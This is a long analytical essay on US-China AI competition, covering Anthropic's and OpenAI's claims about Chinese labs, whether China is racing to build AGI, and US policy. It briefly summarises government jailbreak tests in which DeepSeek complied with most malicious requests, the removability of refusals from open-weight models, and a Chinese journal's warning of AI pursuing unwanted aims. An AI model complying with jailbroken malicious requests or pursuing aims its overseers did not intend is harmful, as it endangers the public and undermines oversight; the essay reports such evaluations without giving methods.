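Open weights also let Chinese companies gain foreign users without having the chips to serve them. CAISI, for example, ran V4 on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips in the cloud. An American business can do the same, so a Chinese model's popularity abroad is weak evidence of how much compute China has. The Chinese developer gains influence and reputation, but whoever owns the chips can collect the fees for running the model.

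## What American AI companies say about China

Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned about Chinese AI labs, with which they compete. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. It considers that lead too short and wants the United States to extend it to between one and two years. OpenAI has warned about Chinese AI in a submission to the White House and in regular reports on the misuse of ChatGPT.

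### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

*2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which Anthropic published on 14 May 2026, begins by arguing that the countries that build the most capable AI will shape the rules for using it. Anthropic wants those countries to be democracies. It argues that dictatorships have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited how much they could repress people, and that AI could do this work instead. Anthropic adds that the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

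Anthropic then argues that compute will decide who leads. It grants that talent, data and better algorithms matter, but says researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A country with more chips should therefore make more discoveries, and its advantage should grow as AI does more of the research. By this reasoning, Chinese labs should be falling behind. Anthropic says they have avoided this by getting American computing power through smuggling and foreign data centres, and by distilling American models. It thinks that if the United States and its allies stop both, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

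In the paper's hopeful scenario for 2028, all the leading labs are in the United States, and Chinese companies sell AI only to a small group of autocracies. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are "only a few months behind" and win customers abroad because they are cheap. Outside testers already measure a gap of a few months, so the bad scenario is partly a continuation of the present.

Anthropic does not show how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, about 14 points a year, that lead would be 14 to 28 points. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April, the best public American model was about 6 points ahead. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. But Lennart Heim estimated a ratio of about ten in 2025, and Chinese labs still stayed within months of the frontier. The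 two estimates may not count the same chips, but a ratio of that size evidently doesn't guarantee a lead of a year.

Some of the conduct Anthropic wants to stop is legal. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia, on chips they could not import into China. It explains that American law restricts the sale of the chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change this, but the Senate had not passed it. Anthropic also calls covert distillation "systematic industrial espionage", yet asks Congress to clarify that it is illegal.

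Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest over the quality of models, their adoption at home, their sale abroad and political stability. A few paragraphs later, it still uses the phrase "the race for global AI leadership".

### The party, the companies and the people

Anthropic says it "deeply respects the Chinese people" and does not want to undermine their interests or ingenuity. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and acknowledges that more and more researchers in Chinese labs worry about the dangers. It also says it is concerned about any powerful authoritarian system with advanced AI. These passages are good evidence against the charge that Anthropic sees Chinese people as a menace.

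Anthropic is less careful to separate the party from the companies. It writes of "the CCP's AI efforts" when it means the work of private labs, and attributes an "inability to manufacture enough advanced chips" to the party itself. The title of its bad scenario refers to a "CCP-controlled AI ecosystem". The Chinese government blocked the sale to Meta of Manus, a company from that ecosystem.

Anthropic had made a similar argument when it tightened its rules for customers on 4 September 2025. It already refused to serve China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in a country it doesn't serve. The Decoder reported that the rule also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, and could affect ByteDance, Tencent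 and Alibaba.

Anthropic's main reason for the rule was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or work with the intelligence services, whatever "the personal preferences of the individuals at those companies". This argument concerns legal pressure rather than loyalty, and the rule depends on who owns a company, not where its employees were born. Anthropic's commercial reason was that Chinese companies could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American ones.

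The announcement described China as one of several "adversarial nations", wording that upset the researcher Yao. He resigned 15 days later, after almost a year at Anthropic, where he had worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He said he couldn't explain the other 60% of his decision because most of it involved internal information. He still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI.

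Yao's account shows that the language made him less willing to stay at Anthropic. It doesn't show how his Chinese colleagues felt, or whether he would have stayed if the announcement had named the Chinese government instead of China. In the 2028 paper, eight months later, Anthropic mostly wrote about the CCP. That would have met part of his objection, though there is no evidence that Anthropic changed its wording because of him.

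### A comparison of safeguards

Anthropic argues that Chinese labs take fewer precautions than American ones. It cites a count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. It also cites a comparison by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, of how models respond to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

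According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, while the American models complied with 8%. Anthropic reports these figures correctly. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested.

The American models CAISI tested were three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Hansen, a reporter for the technology site MeriTalk, pointed out that CAISI left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that has produced misinformation and hateful language. The 8% therefore describes models from OpenAI and Anthropic, not the American industry as a whole.

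The test design may also have helped the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran every model from its weights, which can't be right for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep those weights private. In a 2026 test, CAISI ran Chinese models on its own servers and used the closed American models through cloud services, with the companies' extra safety filters switched on. If it did the same in 2025, it compared Chinese models without those filters to closed American models with them. Filters probably don't explain the whole difference, since one of the four American models, gpt-oss, has open weights, and TechRepublic puts the American models' compliance at only 5 to 12%. A criminal who downloaded DeepSeek's weights would also be running the model without extra filters.

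Anthropic wrote that the pattern had continued in newer Chinese models, and cited Kimi K2.5's willingness to answer questions about weapons of mass destruction. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. But it never refused to build working attacks on software when the testers didn't say that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

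The 94% figure is accurate for one DeepSeek model from 2025, but it was a poor description of Chinese models in general by the summer of 2026. Z.AI had published no safeguard results of its own, which supports Anthropic's complaint about disclosure. Refusals offer less protection in any open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, because users can remove them.

### Replies to the 2028 paper

Jeffrey Ding replied in his newsletter ChinAI that Anthropic had written dogma, because it never considered how an opponent might respond. Besides doubting the two-year timetable, he questioned how quickly advanced AI would change the balance of power. Anthropic had claimed that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years", citing a discussion of the war in Ukraine. In his research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, Ding found that they took decades to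 transform economies and armies. Electricity did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons.

He also disputed the assumption that China would put AI to use faster. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. He doubted that repression would spread around the world just because Chinese models kept pace. People once made the opposite mistake about the internet, expecting it to bring democracy wherever it went.

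Anthropic's claim that a close race discourages caution is more plausible, but Jeffrey Ding doubted that a large American lead would necessarily be safer. He cited theoretical work by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors make a race more dangerous at low levels of capability and less dangerous at high ones. Anthropic doesn't promise that American labs would use a two-year lead to slow down, or consider how an American government might misuse it.

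A reader who admired Jeffrey Ding's book objected that he had not taken seriously the possibility that AI would improve enormously and quickly, especially by helping to build its successors. Ding discussed this only through one OpenAI experiment, in which three engineers spent their Fridays cleaning up bad code that AI had written. The reader has a point about capability, since the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 157.7 in April to more than 166 in October, slightly faster than the earlier trend. But a better model doesn't by itself make an army or a business reorganise, so Ding's evidence about adoption still counts against "weeks, not years".

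The two sides would give different advice even if they agreed on every fact about China today. If AI transforms military power by 2028, a temporary lead matters a great deal. If the change takes 20 years, China has time to build its own chip industry, and US export controls may have encouraged it to do so.

### OpenAI on DeepSeek

OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan on 13 March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" in the proposals. He wrote that the CCP could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law requires the company to hand over users' data on demand.

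Lehane offered no evidence that the state controlled DeepSeek. The company's known funding came from its founder's hedge fund and, later, from a funding round led by commercial companies. The treatment of Manus's founders shows that the risk of legal compulsion is real, but a government that already controlled DeepSeek would not need to compel it. OpenAI's argument would have been sound if it had claimed only that the state could put pressure on the company.

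OpenAI's privacy warning also did not distinguish between using DeepSeek's app and running its models privately. The software developer Hartford, who thinks CAISI's report on DeepSeek was unfair, agrees that prompts typed into the app go to servers in China and that this is a real concern. But someone who downloads the weights and runs them on a private computer can do so without sending DeepSeek anything. OpenAI listed "freely available" as part of the danger to users' privacy, but the open weights allow a careful user to avoid that danger.

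Lehane also claimed that DeepSeek's models more readily explained how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property. CAISI's later results make this believable. But he gave no evidence for presenting it as reflecting the CCP's attitude to American property rights. Weak safeguards have simpler explanations, such as a small company spending its limited time on capability. Z.AI also works under the CCP, yet its GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests.

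In the same document, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, counting 781 bills proposed that year. It also asked for the right to train on copyrighted works. Lehane wrote that without that right, and with Chinese developers free to use any data, "the race for AI is effectively over". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported these requests together with OpenAI's proposals against DeepSeek. The Internet Governance Project (2025), an academic group that studies internet policy, accused OpenAI of playing "the geopolitical card" and urging the government to ban a competitor.

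OpenAI proposed something narrower than a general ban. It suggested that data centres in friendly countries could be required to exclude Chinese equipment, and Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". But OpenAI had just told the government that DeepSeek was a risk to both privacy and security, so the rule would probably have kept out OpenAI's most famous Chinese competitor.

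### Bender's objections to OpenAI's threat reports

In July 2025, Emily Bender responded to a story by the broadcaster NPR about OpenAI's latest report on people who misuse its models. She wrote that presenting China as the evil that OpenAI defends everyone against helps the company's lobbying, shifts responsibility away from it, distracts from other harms and makes its surveillance of users seem normal.

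OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ten cases. OpenAI thought four of them likely began in China. It linked two to Russia or Russian speakers, and one each to Iran, North Korea, the Philippines and Cambodia, with varying confidence. The Chinese cases fill 18 of the 42 pages of case studies, or 43%, which is close to their share of the cases. OpenAI identified the culprit most precisely in the Philippines, an American ally, where it named a marketing company that had used ChatGPT to write thousands of comments, many praising President Marcos.

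In one Chinese case, users generated criticism of a Taiwanese game about resisting the CCP. They also spread a false sexual accusation against Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, for which ChatGPT wrote 220 comments. A user claimed to work for China's propaganda department, which OpenAI said it couldn't verify. OpenAI linked another case to two hacking groups that others had already attributed to the Chinese state, but found that ChatGPT had given the hackers nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere. Most of the influence operations reached few real people. OpenAI stressed these limits, which a company trying to stir up fear of China would be unlikely to do.

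The press coverage fits Bender's description better. KPBS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), a copy of the NPR story, opens with Chinese propagandists and reaches the other countries only near the end. As Bender complained, its only sources are OpenAI's reports and an OpenAI investigator, Ben Nimmo. A photo caption says the Chinese government "likely" ran four of the operations, although OpenAI had said only that they likely came from China. Nimmo added to the emphasis on China by telling reporters about the "growing range of covert operations" from there.

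The second paragraph of OpenAI's summary directly supports Bender's point about lobbying, since it refers to the company's White House submission and repeats the phrase "democratic AI". She is also right that the operators were using OpenAI's product and that the company had not marked ChatGPT's text to make it easier to detect. OpenAI presents the misuse mainly as something it caught, but it can count only the cases it found.

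Her complaint about neglected harms is partly mistaken, because OpenAI did cover fraud, both in the Cambodian case and in the fake job applications it linked to North Korea. But it attributed none of the ten cases to an American group, and did not discuss people whose mental health suffers when they use chatbots. The criticism about surveillance is the most serious, and has little to do with China. OpenAI could describe an operator's internal performance review only because it could read what the operator typed, and it can read what other users type without a warrant.

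Later reports continued to cover several countries. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation, a Cambodian crime network, and Chinese-language accounts that sought help with phishing. In the contents list of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), however, China is the only country named in a heading, for a case called "Cyber Special Operations".

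Bender therefore has a good case that OpenAI benefits from these reports, but the charge that they are Sinophobic is weak because OpenAI accused particular users of particular acts and did not generalise to Chinese people. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, valued such reports as "a brief window" into misuse around the world, which he expected to close once the culprits could run models on their own computers.

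### Interested speakers and checkable claims

Anthropic and OpenAI would both gain from restrictions on Chinese labs. If American customers could not use cheap Chinese models, some would pay for Claude or ChatGPT instead. Anthropic's hopeful scenario, in which Chinese companies hardly compete outside a few autocracies, would also be very good for its sales.

The companies cite competition with China to support different domestic policies. OpenAI told the government that state laws would burden American developers and help China. Anthropic argues that a close contest makes governments reluctant to regulate AI "for fear of falling behind", and wants a longer lead over China partly for that reason. OpenAI's submission, made 14 months before Anthropic's argument, is an example of this pressure on governments.

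Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's rule against selling to Chinese-controlled companies the first of its kind from an American AI company. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the rule could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic may have expected to gain more by denying its competitors access to Claude, but risking that much revenue suggests that its leaders believe at least some of what they say about China.

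A company with a motive to exaggerate can still be right, and it often has information that nobody else has. Claims about Chinese models are unusually easy to check, because anyone with enough chips can download and run most of the best ones. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found it about as capable as an American model from six months before, which supports Anthropic's estimate of "several months". Anthropic also wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be giving up open weights, which was at best half right. Alibaba has since kept Qwen4-Max closed, but Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

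OpenAI's attributions are harder to verify. Outsiders can look up the posts and the fake accounts, and Meta, which had its own evidence, provided the first lead on one of the Chinese operations. But only OpenAI has the prompts that connect the posts to the people who wrote them. It could let independent researchers examine a sample under a confidentiality agreement, which would protect its methods better than publishing the sample.

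Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead will be easy to test in 2028 with the indexes that measure the gap now.

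## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Anthropic and OpenAI base their advice on a contest with China to build the most powerful AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that China is taking part. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), he argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

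Ó hÉigeartaigh was writing about a strong version of the race narrative, in which AI soon does much of the research that improves AI, so the country in front at that moment pulls further ahead and turns its lead into permanent power. He grants that this could happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which he calls it "plausible" that a leader will one day be able to keep its advantage indefinitely. He also accepts that the US and China are rivals in AI, as in other fields. But he thinks the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

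### Where the story came from

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors and draws on their joint research, so it isn't an independent check on his work.

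Such cases show that American executives had a motive to exaggerate, but they don't show what China's leaders intend. American alarm also had a real cause. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was imminent and thought that current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke claimed only that China was "not presently racing", and they conceded that its approach to governing AI was imperfect.

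### What the government's plans aim at

The 2017 plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the Chinese AI industry by 2030, or about $190 billion in today's dollars. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* compares this with a forecast of $827 billion for the world market in 2030. China's share would be less than a quarter, which suggests ordinary industrial ambition. But the target is weak evidence about whether China is racing to build AGI, because the State Council set it five years before ChatGPT, when officials were mainly interested in uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars.

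In August 2025 the State Council published details of the AI+ initiative. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, summarises the initiative's goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. According to Transformer, the document doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

The Chinese government released its current five-year plan in March 2026. It mentions AI 52 times in the plan, about five times as often as in the previous one, and devotes a chapter to computing power. On AGI, it promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

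The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that does many kinds of task without necessarily matching people at them. The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* in spring 2023. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, describes what followed. A commentary in the party newspaper People's Daily explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI, and described the technology as being in its "early stages". The industry ministry then invited bids for AGI projects, some of them for data centres with 1,024 chips, at a time when American companies were building clusters about a hundred times as large.

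These plans address problems that China already has. Its population is ageing and has shrunk for four years in a row, which VandeHei thinks helps to explain the government's interest in robots. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which transformed economies without giving one country permanent control over other countries.

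If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, many Americans have made a serious mistake about China by assuming that its leaders must share Silicon Valley's ambition. That assumption is almost the reverse of the stereotype Kerry McInerney described, in which Chinese people are alien by nature.

### What the heads of the labs say

Several Chinese executives want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of Moonshot, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.AI), spoke of research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world".

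Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's "ultimate goal" and gave a commercial reason that isn't specific to China. He expects AGI to have more than 80% of human capabilities, and since wages make up half of the world's economic output, he thinks it would create the world's largest industry.

Chinese experts disagree about AGI. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Zhu Songchun, the head of a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He thinks a true AGI would need a body to act in the physical world.

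Moonshot has given foreign audiences a different impression. Its president, Yutong Zhang, was on a panel at Davos with a Tencent executive and a Chinese policy scholar. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's “AI+” Policy* reports that the panellists broadly agreed that China treats AI as a way to raise productivity, not as a race for AGI. This account and Yang's can both be true, because the panel was describing national policy and Yang was describing his own ambition, though speakers at an international conference also have good reason to sound unthreatening.

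Since Ó hÉigeartaigh made his argument, Chinese companies have moved closer to the kind of AI on which the strong race narrative depends. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, that Chinese developers were pursuing systems that improve themselves. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) says in *Trump on superintelligence* that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and thinks Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

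The best Chinese models are only three or four months behind on standard tests, so it has become hard to argue that only American companies are in the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is better supported where it concerns the Chinese government.

### How much the state spends and directs

In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project for OpenAI, intended to spend $100 billion a year. The Chinese money also covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing, and much of it is loans and insurance. Bankers who need to be repaid are unlikely to put it all into one uncertain technology.

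China's private companies have also spent less than their American rivals. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan for computing over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent $206 billion on capital investments in 2024. Transformer points out that Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison is becoming less useful, since DeepSeek raised about $15 billion in November 2026. Commercial companies led that round, though, so it is better evidence about investors than about the state.

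Export controls do not seem to fully explain why China has not built American-sized clusters, although believers in the race can argue that it would do so if the controls had not kept the best chips out. ChinaTalk points out that, by one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but their owners had scattered them among many small data centres and left a lot of them underused. The government could have brought some of them together without importing any more.

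China's reluctance to import American chips is even stronger evidence that it isn't racing to build AGI. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But in ChinaTalk's July 2026 podcast *Kimi and Xi*, Jordan Schneider says the Chinese government would rather make Alibaba and ByteDance wait for Chinese chips than let them buy American ones. Waiting makes sense if the important years are still far off. A government that expected AGI in 2027 or 2028, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would probably buy every chip it could get. Beijing may also fear that Washington will cut off the supply again, but a country in a short race would have little to lose by buying chips in the meantime.

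Local governments are adding computing power too. The city of Beijing planned to add 50,000 petaflops in the second half of 2026, according to *China, long seen as the world’s factory, is now building AI* (Deng, 2026). If the city is counting operations on 16-bit numbers, that is roughly the computing power of 50,000 Nvidia H100s. This is a large investment for one city, but about half the size of a single big American cluster.

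The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders loosen their grip on companies to encourage growth when they feel behind in technology, and tighten it when they feel strong. By this account, better Chinese models could lead Beijing to interfere more, which foreigners might mistake for the start of a race.

### Signs of growing interest in Beijing

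Official interest in advanced AI has grown since DeepSeek's success. Within weeks of R1's release, Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the field was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". He also called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Some people in China, then, also describe AI as a contest between powers, though the story about superintelligence comes mainly from Americans.

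China's armed forces also buy commercial AI, as Anthropic has pointed out, so the government's aims are not only economic. But an army can buy current models for existing tasks without expecting AGI.

Beijing has also become more protective of its researchers and technology. Reuters reported that the authorities had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that they would reveal secrets or that Washington would detain them as bargaining chips. The government later blocked the sale of Manus. Rendall and colleagues still see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese labs continue to publish papers and model weights that a country in a desperate race would keep secret.

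According to jacquesthibs, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with aims that people neither expected nor wanted, and that such AI might wipe out humanity. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. Less than two months earlier, VandeHei had written that China did not worry much about "humanity-ending rogue AI".

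The article can support either side. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to be careful but also to reach it first, and *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown. The article weakens the claim that everyone in authority sees AI as a technology like electricity, though it may reflect the views of the journal's editors and not a change of policy.

### Chinese work on AI safety

In February 2025, Chinese scientists and policy experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association with government support. They intended it as a counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. At the launch, during a summit in Paris, they proposed cooperation to prevent "substantial AI risks". That July, Premier Li presented a plan for governing AI worldwide, and a year later Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain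 under human control.

Giving speeches and forming associations is easy, and the labs have been slow to follow with action. In the count Anthropic cited, only three of 13 labs had published safety test results. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk got the impression from visiting Chinese labs that they make their models exactly as safe as the law requires, because they are short of computing power.

The law does slow companies down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for permission to offer it to the public. But regulators mainly want to control what a chatbot says, and a licence to release a model doesn't limit how powerful a model the company may build. Ottinger's colleague Aqib Zakaria thinks regulators don't check whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Irene Zhang partly disagrees, because she expects officials to stay in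 close informal contact with the labs.

The United States has made cooperation harder. According to the Wire China essay, the international network of safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Relations improved in November 2026, when Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and announced they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

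### How the story could make itself true

Even if China is not racing to build AGI, the belief that it is can start a race. American leaders who believe it have a reason to speed up, restrict China's access to chips and refuse to negotiate. Chinese leaders then see a rival trying to dominate them and may decide they have to respond, which the Americans will take as proof that they were right.

Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, saw an early stage of this in Shanghai in July 2025. The Trump administration had just published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting told her group that the plan made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

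Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the leaders don't all have to believe in superintelligence. Some will push for AGI because they expect it to bring lasting dominance. Others will think this is fantasy but support many of the same policies because they don't want to fall behind in an important technology. He compares the situation to nuclear deterrence, which he doubts would have worked if the leaders had held very different ideas of what the bombs could do.

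If China did start racing, this alone wouldn't prove the American story had caused it. American companies are competing with one another, so Beijing would have to deal with increasingly powerful American models even if nobody in Washington mentioned China. The reasons Chinese officials gave would be better evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning would look correct if they cited export controls and American talk of dominance, whereas citing AI that improves itself would suggest they were reacting to the technology.

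ChinaTalk suggests watching for a sharp concentration of resources together with a change of tone in public statements. The table lists these and other possible signs.

| Possible sign | Position in early December 2026 | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The state pools the labs' chips in one project | No public evidence | Very little |
| Leaders set a target date for AGI | The five-year plan promises only to "explore" it | A wish for prestige |
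| The state buys every advanced chip on offer | It prefers to wait for Chinese chips | Ordinary economic demand |
| Labs stop releasing their weights | Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, but Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro | Profit, or fear of misuse |
| The state restricts researchers' travel | It has begun to | Fear of losing technology or of arrests abroad |

A government takeover of a single AI lab would be ambiguous evidence that China is racing to build AGI. Irene Zhang imagines Beijing partly nationalising a company whose new model is exceptionally good at hacking, so that the state can use the model first and release only a weaker version. Three of her colleagues at ChinaTalk gave this a 15% chance. Officials might do it to protect China from cyberattacks, without aiming for AGI.

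If the Chinese government pooled several labs' chips, as it does in *AI 2027*, that would be much harder to explain as anything other than a race to build AGI. It would take computing power away from the businesses that the AI+ initiative is supposed to help, so Beijing would have to want something more than their growth.

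## How the race narrative has shaped American policy

American officials have cited the race with China as a reason to restrict chip exports, to allow them, to spend more on military AI and to regulate AI companies less. Some of these policies contradict each other, so the race narrative can't have produced them all in the same way. It probably changed the outcome where officials took steps that had significant drawbacks and that they would otherwise have had little reason to take. Where the decision came before the narrative, or where money and domestic politics are enough to explain it, the narrative served more as a justification.

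### From the 2021 commission to the chip controls

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in 2021 that the United States was not prepared for China's progress in AI. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and many of its members came from the technology industry. According to Transformer, the commission asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the armed forces and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose by much less than the commission wanted, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

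In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the restrictions to a few officials who knew one another from a Georgetown University research centre and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission.

These controls are the best example of the narrative changing a decision. They cost American chip companies sales in a huge market, so the industry's interests don't explain them, and people who had made the argument about China helped write the policy. But the narrative was probably not yet about AGI. Transformer says that fear of AGI partly drove the controls, but also says that senior officials became seriously worried about AGI only after ChatGPT was released, a month after the controls. Ordinary military and technological rivalry would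 have been reason enough for them in 2022.

By the end of Biden's term, the stronger version had taken hold. In January 2025 his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also introduced controls on some model weights. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The withdrawal also removed the special export category for model weights, which Chinese spies steal in *AI 2027*.

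### The Action Plan and the fight over state laws

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, then argued that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Trump can't have been responding to R1, so Sacks was using China to justify a decision Trump had already made.

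The race narrative's influence is less obvious in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, though the plan opens with a line about a race for global dominance. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially for the Pentagon. OpenAI had asked for much of this in a March submission that, by Transformer's count, mentions China more than 30 times and in every proposal. An administration friendly to business might have adopted most of the plan even without a foreign rival.

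Opponents of state AI laws have used the same argument. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

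In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that supporters warned the United States would lose the race to China without the ban. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

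On 29 September 2026 he signed another order, telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that regulators had 60 days to define the new term, as part of an attempt to bring state rules under federal oversight. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House.

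Samm Sacks, the China specialist who heard complaints about the Action Plan in Shanghai, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Senate vote is a good counterexample. Another is SB 53, a weaker successor to SB 1047 that California passed despite similar warnings about losing to China.

### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

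The Trump administration has changed its policy on selling chips to China several times. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed to comply with the export controls, and three months later it allowed sales again (Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Later that year it approved sales of the more powerful H200. These chips had to pass through the United States first so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

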